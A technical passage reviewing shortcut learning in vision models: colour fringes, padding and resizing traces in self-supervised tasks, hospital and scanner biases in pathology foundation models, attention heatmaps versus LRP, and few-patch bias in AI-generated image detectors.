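If the two patches touch, the network can work out their relative position without recognising the cat. It can match a line that leaves one patch on the right and enters the other on the left at the same height, or a texture that continues from one to the other. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide, and shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels in a random direction. With these precautions and a fix for colour, the network chose correctly in 38.4% of cases, which is about as well as people do and compares with 12.5% by chance.

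The random shifts may have little effect. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that a convolutional network can match simple patterns at any offset. When they shifted all the patches in a set by the same amount, accuracy on later tasks rose by about half a point. They also doubt that matching lines is always harmful, since it may help a network learn simple features.

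### How colour fringes reveal position

A lens bends different colours by different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration. In some cameras this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving green and magenta fringes along sharp edges. If the green image is 0.5% smaller, an edge 200 pixels from the centre shifts inwards by one pixel in green, and an edge 100 pixels from the centre shifts by half a pixel. The direction of the shift points to the centre of the photograph and its size indicates the distance, so the fringes in a patch reveal where the patch came from. Once the network has the positions of both patches, it can solve the task by subtracting one from the other.

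Doersch and colleagues discovered by accident that their network's features could depend on a patch's position in the photograph. When they searched for patches with similar features, some matches came from the same place in their photographs, regardless of what the patches showed. They then trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the colour difference between green and magenta, the error on the best 10% was 0.321.

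Any predictor looks good on its best images, so comparing 0.255 with 0.321 is fairer. Even that gap may not come entirely from fringes, because the same step also removes the green of grass, which is usually at the bottom of a photograph.

### Removing the fringes

The first fix, projection, removes the part of each pixel's colour that lies along the green–magenta direction a = (−1, 2, −1):

x′ = x − a(a · x)/6

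A greenish pixel with red, green and blue values of (100, 160, 100) has a · x = 120. Subtracting 20 times a gives (120, 120, 120), which is grey. The second fix, colour dropping, replaces two of the three colour channels in each patch with faint noise. The two fixes worked about equally well. On a standard object detection test, the network scored 45.7 after training with projection and 46.3 with colour dropping, compared with 39.8 without such training.

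Both fixes also destroy useful colour information. Chroma blurring, which Mundhenk and colleagues introduced, keeps more of it. They separate each image into brightness and two colour channels, then average the colour channels over squares of 13 by 13 pixels and leave the brightness alone. This removes narrow fringes but keeps larger patches of colour, and people often can't see the difference. Compared with colour dropping, chroma blurring raised accuracy by 2.0 points on bird species and 0.9 points on car models, which makes sense because colour patterns are important for identifying birds.

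Mundhenk and colleagues also turned some photographs upside down and made the network report the orientation as well as the arrangement. Fringes are roughly symmetric around the centre, so they look the same either way up, and a network that used only fringes would get the combined answer wrong half the time. Adding the orientation task improved accuracy by another 1.5 points on average. Part of that gain may come from the task being harder, and the fringes still help with the arrangement.

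### Jigsaw puzzles and counting

In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) measured how much damage each shortcut does. Their network receives nine shuffled tiles from a photograph and has to pick their order from a fixed list. They left random gaps between the tiles, gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels slightly to hide fringes. They then left out one precaution at a time. The last column shows how well the features worked for object detection.

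| Precautions | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 52.6 |
| No gaps | 98% | 47.7 |
| No brightness and contrast correction | 90% | 43.5 |
| No colour shifts | 89% | 51.1 |

Each shortcut made the network better at puzzles and worse at detection, but the gain on puzzles is a poor predictor of the loss in detection. The shortcut of matching brightness and contrast raised the puzzle score by only two points but lowered the detection score by nine, almost twice the drop from leaving out the gaps.

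Resizing software leaves traces too. In *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro, 2017), a network learns features that should behave like counts. The features of an image shrunk to half its width and height should equal the sum of the features of four equal tiles cut from the original. If the network can recognise which inputs were shrunk, it can meet this requirement without counting. It could output the colour histogram of the shrunk image and a quarter of each tile's histogram, and the sums would roughly match.

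Noroozi and colleagues checked whether networks recognise shrinking by training with one resizing method and testing with another. A network trained with the Lanczos method had an error of 0.19 on images resized the same way and 1.02 on images resized with linear interpolation. Choosing the method at random during training kept the error between 0.29 and 0.37 and raised the detection score to 51.4, from 49.2 with the best single method.

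### Automatic shortcut removal

All of these fixes required someone to notice the shortcut first. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, instead trained a second network, the "lens", to alter each image so that the task becomes harder. In its simplest form, the lens minimises

−L_task + λ Σ ‖x − lens(x)‖²

The first term rewards it for increasing the main network's loss. The second penalises changes to the image x, and λ sets the balance. Clues that are easy to exploit should also be removable with small changes to the image.

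They first tested this with artificial shortcuts. The task was to predict how far an image had been rotated, and they shifted the colour channels in a direction that indicated the correct rotation. A classifier using the resulting features recognised objects with 19.3% accuracy, down from 81.8% without the shortcut. With the lens, accuracy recovered to 73.5%.

Removing natural shortcuts gave smaller gains, partly because the usual manual precautions were already in place. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 42.1% for features from the relative-position task and from 37.2% to 40.9% for features from the jigsaw task. In the relative-position task, the lens mostly removed colour fringes at sharp edges. In the jigsaw task, it changed colours near the borders of the image, which suggests that the network had been matching colours between tiles.

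The lens can also remove useful features. In the rotation task, it hid dogs' eyes and noses, which show how a picture is rotated but also help identify a dog. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined features from the altered and original images. They define a shortcut only relative to the training task, because even a watermark is useful if the next task is to detect watermarks.

### Zero-padding

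Zero-padding gives a convolutional network information about where in an image something is, even though the network applies the same filters at every position. Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 1 and a filter adds up three neighbours. With zeros beyond the left edge, the first layer outputs 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. The second outputs 5, 8, 9, 9, and the third 13, 22, 26, 27. Each layer carries the effect of the edge one position further in, and the values show how far away the edge is. Zero-padding may also explain why C3D relies on the first and last frames of a clip.

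Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained on ImageNet. They froze the networks and trained one small convolutional layer, without padding, to predict a map from their features. The correct map rises steadily from left to right and is the same for every image. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps.

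| Input to the small layer | Photographs | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 features | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The test with the black image is the most convincing because, without a border effect, every filter would give the same output at every position of a uniform image. The position information therefore has to come from the padding.

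Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation on photographs to 0.38, but this comparison is less reliable because each unpadded layer also trims the edges of its input. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer shrinks from 14 by 14 positions to 2 by 2, which would make any map harder to predict. The same problem affects another of the paper's results, in which VGG-16 scored 12.3% at labelling every pixel of an image when trained without padding, compared with 23.1% with it.

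ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions, but this doesn't remove position information, because individual channels encode it, as *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains. Geirhos and colleagues were therefore probably wrong that a convolutional network could not have told stars from moons by their location, since in principle it could with zero-padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of padding, found that position information improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

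### Can a network tell that a photograph was cropped?

If patches reveal their position, a crop should be detectable, because its centre no longer matches the centre of the lens. In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) trained a network on about 700,000 Flickr photographs, half of which they had cropped to between 50% and 90% of their original width and height. One part of the network processes 16 small patches in full detail, and the other processes a thumbnail of the whole picture. The table shows how often the network was right about whether a photograph was cropped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

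| Test photographs | Both parts | Thumbnail only | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 86% | 79% | 77% |
| Flickr in greyscale | 81% | 78% | 72% |
| Upright | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Tilted | 71% | 58% | 70% |
| Textures | 66% | 54% | 67% |
| Smooth surfaces | 50% | 51% | 55% |

Sixteen people who judged 100 of the Flickr photographs were right 67% of the time.

The thumbnail part seems to rely on how people compose photographs. A face cut in half suggests a crop, but tilted shots and close-ups of textures lack such clues. The patches still work on those images but fail on blank walls, which have no edges to show fringes. The last four rows come from small sets of 15 to 127 of the researchers' own pictures, so only large differences mean much.

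Van Hoorick and Vondrick also tested the fringes directly by shrinking the green channel slightly more in the test photographs, which made the network better at locating patches. This is stronger evidence than Doersch and colleagues had, because it changed the fringes but not the scene. The network used clues other than colour too. It assigned a single patch to the correct one of 16 positions 21% of the time with colour and 15% without it, compared with 6% by chance. Another clue is vignetting, the slight darkening of a photograph towards its corners. Exaggerating it also helped the network locate patches, but did little for crop detection.

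The network also estimates which part of the original frame is missing. In the published examples, its estimates are often close, though it fails on some compositions.

The researchers had to block several shortcuts that their own setup created. A cropped picture has fewer pixels, so resizing it to a standard thumbnail leaves different traces. To hide these traces, they resized every picture three times to random sizes with random methods. When they tested this by shrinking pictures instead of cropping them, accuracy for the thumbnail part fell to 50%, so the resizing traces no longer helped. They used another random resize to stop the network from comparing the scale of the patches with that of the thumbnail.

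### What CLIP records about the camera

The features of widely used image models still contain these traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a feature vector for other systems to use. Some were trained on ImageNet labels, some on images alone, and some, including CLIP, on captioned images.

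The researchers processed ImageNet photographs in different ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each encoder's features. They used six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening and three amounts of resizing. The best caption-trained encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on all three types of processing, compared with 17% by guessing for compression and 33% for the other two. Encoders trained on images alone generally did worst. People often can't see the differences between settings.

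Identifying the camera is harder to test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data, never put one photographer's pictures in both the training and test sets, and hid the central 95% of every image. There were nine manufacturers, so chance was 11%. All caption-trained encoders still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%. Some label-trained encoders stayed below 20%, and no encoder trained on images alone passed 30%.

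The traces also affect which images an encoder treats as similar. The next table shows what share of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). With equal numbers of each type, about 50% would match by chance.

| Encoder | Learned from | Same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 59.0% |
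| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Images alone | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Images alone | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Labels | 53.1% |

These images were not masked, so part of the effect may come from what people photograph with their phones. CLIP stands out, but SigLIP is barely ahead of MoCo v3, so learning from captions can't be the whole explanation.

Ramos and colleagues suspect that a lack of augmentation is the main cause. Training on images alone usually involves heavy augmentation, with random changes to colour and sharpness that make such traces useless. To test this, they trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. The augmented version recorded much less about processing and somewhat less about the camera. But SigLIP, which was trained without heavy augmentation, also records relatively little about compression, so something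 else must matter too.

### When does a trace become a shortcut?

An encoder can record traces of a file's compression without giving wrong answers. Suppose it gives a query picture of a cat a similarity of 0.60 to other cats and 0.50 to dogs, and adds 0.15 when two files have the same compression. If all the files match, cats score 0.75 and dogs 0.65. If none of the others match the query, the scores stay at 0.60 and 0.50, so cats score higher in both cases. But if only the dogs match the query's compression, they score 0.65 against 0.60 for the cats, and the answer is wrong.

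Ramos and colleagues ran this experiment with a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy barely fell when the test image was processed differently from all the training images, or when the processing was assigned at random. For some encoders, it changed substantially when the test image shared its processing only with training images that had the correct label, or only with those that had wrong labels. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained with captions were the most sensitive, and those trained on images alone were the least.

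The camera has a similar effect on image search. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture to search for the other. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates all came from the same type of camera as the query than when they all came from the other type. Some encoders that were nearly perfect in the easier setting ranked the right picture first in less than 85% of searches in the harder one.

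A trace can therefore mislead only if it is correlated with the answer in the data that the system learns from or searches. In the relative-position task this correlation is unavoidable, because position determines the answer. In ordinary classification it depends on how people collected the images. For example, one hospital may supply most of the tumour slides and use its own stain and scanner, or all the fake images in a dataset may come from one generator. The trace becomes a shortcut in the narrower sense if the correlation no longer holds when the system is used.

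The correlation doesn't have to exist when the encoder is trained. Ramos and colleagues kept the encoders' weights fixed in these tests, so a model that was harmless on one collection can fail on another. Saving all files with the same settings should reduce differences in compression, but it can't remove differences between lenses, and traces of earlier processing may survive.

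## What is learned when one label covers thousands of patches?

One diagnosis can label a whole microscope slide. The slides used in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) had 10,454 patches on average. Only a few patches on a slide may show disease, but the stain and the scanner leave traces in every one.

Most systems for such slides use multiple instance learning, which trains on the slide's label without any indication of which patches justify it. Software divides the tissue image into patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a vector of features. An aggregator weights these vectors and combines them into one vector for the whole slide. A small classifier then predicts the slide's label from that vector.

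The encoder is usually a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many slides, mostly without labels. Researchers typically keep its weights fixed and train only the aggregator and classifier. The slide labels then determine how the system uses the encoder's features but don't change the features themselves.

### Attention pooling

The best-known aggregator is the attention pooling that Ilse and colleagues introduced. If hₖ is the feature vector of patch k, the slide's vector is

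z = Σₖ aₖhₖ, with aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(Vhⱼ))

Training sets the matrix V and the vector w. Each patch's score before the softmax depends only on that patch's own features, unlike in a transformer.

Ilse and colleagues proposed that high weights should point to the patches that triggered the label. Drawing the weights on the slide gives a heatmap at almost no extra cost, and this became the usual way to explain such models. But a weight shows only how much of a patch enters the average. Whether the patch supports the diagnosis depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier with weights u and no constant term, the score is

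u · z = Σₖ aₖ(u · hₖ)

so each patch contributes its attention multiplied by its evidence, u · hₖ. Here is an example with three patches and a total score of 1.5.

| Patch | Attention | Evidence | Contribution | Score without this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

An attention heatmap would mark patch 1 as by far the most important, even though patch 1 is evidence against the diagnosis. Patch 3 gets one-seventh as much attention as patch 1 but supplies almost half of the evidence for the diagnosis.

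If patch 1's evidence were 0, it would contribute nothing to the score despite receiving 70% of the attention. Removing it would still raise the score from 2.2 to 7.3, because the other two patches' weights would grow to total 100%. A patch with high attention can therefore dilute the evidence from the others.

Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, also warn that patches with low attention can contribute a lot. They attribute this to the non-linear steps in these networks, but it also happens in the example, which has a linear classifier.

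### Evidence for and against

Hense and colleagues adapted LRP to these models. Their rule treats the attention weights as constants and divides the relevance of each feature d of the slide's vector among the patches:

R(hₖd) = [aₖhₖd / Σᵢ aᵢhᵢd] R(zd)

Adding up a patch's features gives its score. In the three-patch example, the scores are −0.7, 1.2 and 1.0, the same as the contributions. A simpler method, Single, runs the model on each patch alone. Each patch then has an attention weight of 1, so the scores are −1, 6 and 10. Single doesn't account for interactions between patches, but it at least ranks patch 1 last.

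The researchers first tested the methods on bags of handwritten digits, where the correct explanation is known. In one task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 counted for the label and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. They scored each method on how well it ranked supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest, where 1 is perfect. For a model with attention pooling, attention scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for a random ranking. The Single method scored 0.89 and LRP scored 0.91.

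*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in ordinary attention. On another digit task, attention scored 0.87 for finding supporting digits, but only 0.53 when it also had to identify opposing ones. The second test is somewhat unfair because it treats low attention as a sign of opposing evidence, and irrelevant digits should get low attention too. The paper's method trains a second attention map that changes the prediction while staying close to the first. With one map for each kind of evidence, the score rose to 0.90.

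For real slides, Hense and colleagues used a deletion test that removes the highest-scoring patches first, so a lower test score is better. These results are for attention pooling.

| Task | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
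| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

These models accept any number of patches, so the test needs no filler in place of missing patches. Ranking patches by attention clearly beat a random ranking on three of the four tasks, so attention contains some information about what the model used. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was the most faithful method on all four tasks, and also when a transformer combined the patches.

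One slide shows why the sign matters. The patient had an HPV infection, but the model predicted none. The LRP heatmap showed evidence for infection along the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found more lymphocytes at the edge, which is a known indicator of HPV. The attention heatmap could not show this conflict. Neither could Single, which gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97 while the score for the whole slide was close to 0.

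### Do attention heatmaps fail everywhere?

A larger study from the same group, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they often fail, but that the task makes a difference. It compared six methods in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two encoders and three kinds of aggregator. It scored each heatmap by the gap between the two deletion orders, then ranked the six methods and a random ordering from 1 to 7 on each slide.

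The Single method had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and were grouped with the random ordering in the overall comparison. Attention did better against the other methods in classification than in predicting survival or a continuous quantity.

Attention doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the prediction, which probably explains much of this. A survival model may give high attention both to aggressive tumour, which raises the predicted risk, and to a strong immune response, which lowers it. Removing both could leave the prediction unchanged, even if the model relied heavily on each. In tumour detection, by contrast, most of the relevant patches push the prediction in the same direction.

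The ranking of Single above LRP is harder to reconcile with the 2024 results. The ranking seems to depend on the aggregator, because LRP was still the best method for transformers, where patches interact most. LRP can also distinguish irrelevant tissue from tissue that is evidence against the prediction, which Single often can't do.

Attention maps are a reasonable guide to where a pathologist should look first, though they can explain the model's predictions poorly. In Sun and colleagues' model, 87% of the 20 patches with the most attention fell inside the tumour on lymph node slides. But such patches may be neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction. Li and Su (2026) report in *GCE-MIL* that keeping only the selected patches lowered Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, by 0.078, while removing them barely changed the predictions.

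### The hospital as a shortcut

Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, which leaves a hospital's signature across the whole slide. A heatmap over patches therefore cannot show whether a model uses that signature. Even if it marks a tumour correctly, it could still reflect the colour of the stain there. The source tag in the horse pictures, by contrast, sat in one corner, where a heatmap could mark it and an editor could cut it out.

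Public data often link the hospital to the diagnosis. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest collections, has slides from more than 140 institutions. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A network that could identify the code could therefore identify the cancer type too.

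In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured how strongly ten encoders represent the hospital. They took 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres, and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours by the similarity of their features. Their Robustness Index is

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

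Nine of the ten encoders scored below 1, meaning that a patch's neighbours shared its hospital more often than its cancer type. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and UNI2-h scored 0.93. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A linear classifier using Phikon-v2's features could identify the hospital with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

Classification errors were also linked to the hospital a patch came from. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that led to each error. For the two cancers with slides from all five hospitals, about 20% of these neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

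### A new scale

Newer studies use a different version of the index, which leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the centre:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 30 share both class and centre, 5 share only the class and 15 share only the centre. The old index divides the number that share the class by the number that share the centre, which gives 35/45 = 0.78. The new one divides SO by the sum of SO and OS, which gives 5/20 = 0.25. SO equals OS when the old index is 1 and the new one is 0.5. The old index makes differences look smaller because the neighbours that share both class and centre move it towards 1.

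The new version belongs to PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that all 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits. The hospital could be identified from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

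*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of the study, reports that the index ranges from 0.463 to 0.877 and has a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data.

On this benchmark, the hospital no longer dominates in most encoders. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) lists the index for ten encoders before any fine-tuning, and eight average more than 0.5. UNI2-h, which was below 0.5 in 2025, averages 0.76. But the index varies widely between datasets. On lymph node slides, four of the ten encoders fall below 0.5, and Phikon-v2 scores 0.02.

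The encoders' ranking may be more stable than their scores. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied another measure to 20 encoders, and their rankings on three benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.90.

### Raising the correlation step by step

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers use the hospital's signature. They varied how closely hospital matched diagnosis in the training data, using four datasets of skin, breast and lung slides, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals. Cramér's V measures the match from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). With equal numbers of slides per diagnosis and per hospital, V = 0.5 means that 75% of the slides with one diagnosis come from one hospital and 75% of those with the other diagnosis come from the other.

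The researchers trained models at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, always on the same number of slides, and tested them on slides with no correlation. They did this for six encoders and two aggregators, attention pooling and a transformer. A model that classified test slides purely by hospital would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two diagnoses) of 50%.

Accuracy fell across encoders and datasets as the correlation rose. The test slides stayed the same, so this is much better evidence of a shortcut than a classifier's ability to identify the hospital. The summary score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. These are the scores with attention pooling.

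| Encoder | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on images with text, did far better on breast and lung slides. BIFOLD also reports that such models were among the most robust in PathoROB. On lymph nodes, however, KEEP had the lowest score of all.

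AUCC mixes accuracy with robustness. A model that stays at 79% gets about the same score as one that falls from 90% to 88%, 84%, 75% and finally 50%. A low score can therefore mean that the encoder was bad at the task even without a shortcut.

Attention pooling scored 1.2 points higher than the transformer on average. Nearly half of that gap comes from one combination, CONCH on lymph nodes, so it is weak evidence about aggregators in general. The breast dataset is also small, with only 39 slides of the rarer cancer, and at V = 1 all the training examples of that cancer must come from one hospital.

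### Why ComBat often made things worse

The standard correction for differences between laboratories is ComBat, a method from gene-expression research. It estimates how each hospital shifts and rescales every feature, then reverses the effect. In Carretero and colleagues' experiment, ComBat lowered AUCC in 34 of 48 settings, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points.

ComBat's effect depended on the dataset. It helped in 9 of 12 settings on lymph nodes, by up to 7.8 points, but hurt in 11 of 12 on breast slides. The largest loss was 8.5 points, for KEEP on breast slides, where the uncorrected features had done well. The count of 34 of 48 is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the other changes were smaller than one point and the settings share data and encoders.

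The losses may occur because a hospital's average reflects its mix of patients as well as its scanner. Suppose a feature is 0 in benign tissue and 10 in malignant tissue, and hospital A's scanner adds 2 while hospital B's adds nothing. At V = 0.5, three quarters of A's slides are malignant but only a quarter of B's are, so the averages are 9.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Subtracting each hospital's average puts malignant tissue at 2.5 for A and 7.5 for B. The correction therefore increases the difference between the hospitals for the same tissue from 2 to 5.

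Giving ComBat the diagnoses can reduce this problem in the training data. But when V = 1, the hospital and the diagnosis coincide, so no calculation can separate their effects. ComBat also can't be given the diagnosis for a new slide, because it isn't known yet.

Other corrections are incomplete too. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with feature correction and still found drops in performance between hospitals. BIFOLD is more positive, saying that such methods substantially reduce the risk of errors but don't eliminate it.

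### Fine-tuning encoders on matched tissue

Scanning the same tissue several times avoids the problem with hospital averages, because any difference between two scans must come from the equipment. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, uses a public dataset of this kind called PLISM. The dataset contains slices of 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of each of 16,278 locations.

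At each training step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations in two versions. For a patch i in one version, the network has to pick out the same location among all 900 patches of the other. Leaving out some extra weights for similar tissue, the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i and candidate j, and τ = 0.07 controls how strongly the loss punishes close competitors. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so these can't help to find the match. The network has to use the tissue. SPECTRA trains small added matrices with less than 5% as many weights as the encoder, and leaves the original weights fixed.

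Filiot and colleagues also fine-tuned encoders, but their paper doesn't describe the training procedure. The two groups got very similar results on PathoROB for the encoders they have in common.

| Encoder | Original index | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
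| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's figures may be slightly too high, because its developers used the same index to decide when to stop training.

The encoders kept the biological information while making these gains, at least on average. Filiot and colleagues' ten encoders improved from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of slide-level tasks, and SPECTRA improved all seven of its encoders on 38 such tasks. However, several SPECTRA encoders gave less reliable probabilities, and on TCGA slightly fewer of a patch's neighbours belonged to its own class.

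Filiot and colleagues also studied how the scanner changes an encoder's features. In a two-dimensional plot, the patches from each scanner formed a cloud of about the same shape in a different place, which suggests a simple shift that subtraction could undo. The researchers still argue that correcting the final features isn't enough, because fine-tuning made the features robust about eight layers earlier. This shows that fine-tuning changes the inside of the network, but it doesn't show that subtracting a shift measured on matched tissue would fail.

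Simpler training methods may also help. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) made strong random changes to the images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*). *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, which covers soft-tissue tumours, found that some encoders were robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different stains.

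The Robustness Index is still an indirect measure. It depends only on a patch's nearest neighbours, so a classifier might be able to identify the hospital from features with a high index. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure how well a system predicts biomarkers or survival at a new hospital. PLISM also varies only the stain and the scanner, while hospitals also differ in their patients and how they prepare tissue. Repeating Carretero and colleagues' experiment with the fine-tuned encoders would be a more direct test. If fine-tuning removes the shortcut, accuracy should fall much less as V rises.

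## Why does training settle on a few patches when many would serve?

Many patches on a tumour slide show only healthy tissue, so the slide's label is wrong for them. In an image made entirely by an AI generator, the label "generated" is correct for every patch, and any patch could reveal where the image came from. Detectors of such images still tend to rely on a few patches.

### Few-patch bias

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on frames filled with copies of one random patch from an image. The detectors were still 90% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image generator. But masking a single patch of an ordinary image cut the accuracy of existing detectors by 18.7% on average. The researchers call this reliance on a few patches "few-patch bias" and attribute it to "lazy" learning, which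 is unrelated to the lazy aggregation that moves object information into a transformer's background tokens.

The 18.7% figure may overstate the bias. The masks varied in size, and the researchers set the masked pixels to zero, which Jain and colleagues found can itself skew a network's predictions.

To compare patches, Yang and colleagues define the effect of patch (i, j) in image I as

effect = δ(I) − δ(I without patch (i, j)), with δ = score for "generated" − score for "real"

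Occlusion measures a patch's effect by how much δ, the difference between two scores, falls when the patch is blacked out. If δ falls from 5 to 2, the patch's effect is 3. In most detectors, a few patches had large effects and the rest had much smaller ones. Detectors with more even effects also did better on new generators, but they differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that evenness was the reason.

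### Does every patch contain evidence?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, assume the opposite, that modern generators leave defects in only some patches. Their theory gives each patch a fixed probability of being defective. If that probability is low, most patches in a generated image inherit its "fake" label even though they contain no defect.

Single-patch tests support the first view, at least for the generators they cover. In *Look Closer*, the September 2026 study of detection from single patches, detection on faces was 98.7% accurate with the least complex patch and 94.9% accurate with the most complex one. Evidence therefore seems to be widespread but stronger in some patches than in others.

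Zhang and colleagues also show that a whole-image detector can fail to use the generator's traces. They trained one on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats. Its accuracy fell sharply, so it had relied heavily on which animal the image showed.

### Two changes to training

Yang and colleagues try to make the network use evidence from more patches, with a method called Panoptic Patch Learning. The first part of the method makes new training images from real photographs. Stable Diffusion re-creates a photograph with slight changes, and the researchers replace a random half of the photograph's 14 by 14 pixel patches with the re-created versions. They label these composites "generated" and use them in place of about 90% of the original generated images. The patch that would have shown the most obvious trace is now often a real one, so the network has to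 find evidence elsewhere.

The second part compares the tokens of two patches at a time. If d is the distance between them, the loss is

Y d² + (1 − Y) max(0, α − d²)

Y is 1 if both patches are real or both are generated, and 0 otherwise. The first term pulls patches of the same kind together, and the second pushes patches of different kinds apart until d² reaches α, which is 1 here. This loss has a weight of 0.3, and the usual loss on the whole image has a weight of 0.7.

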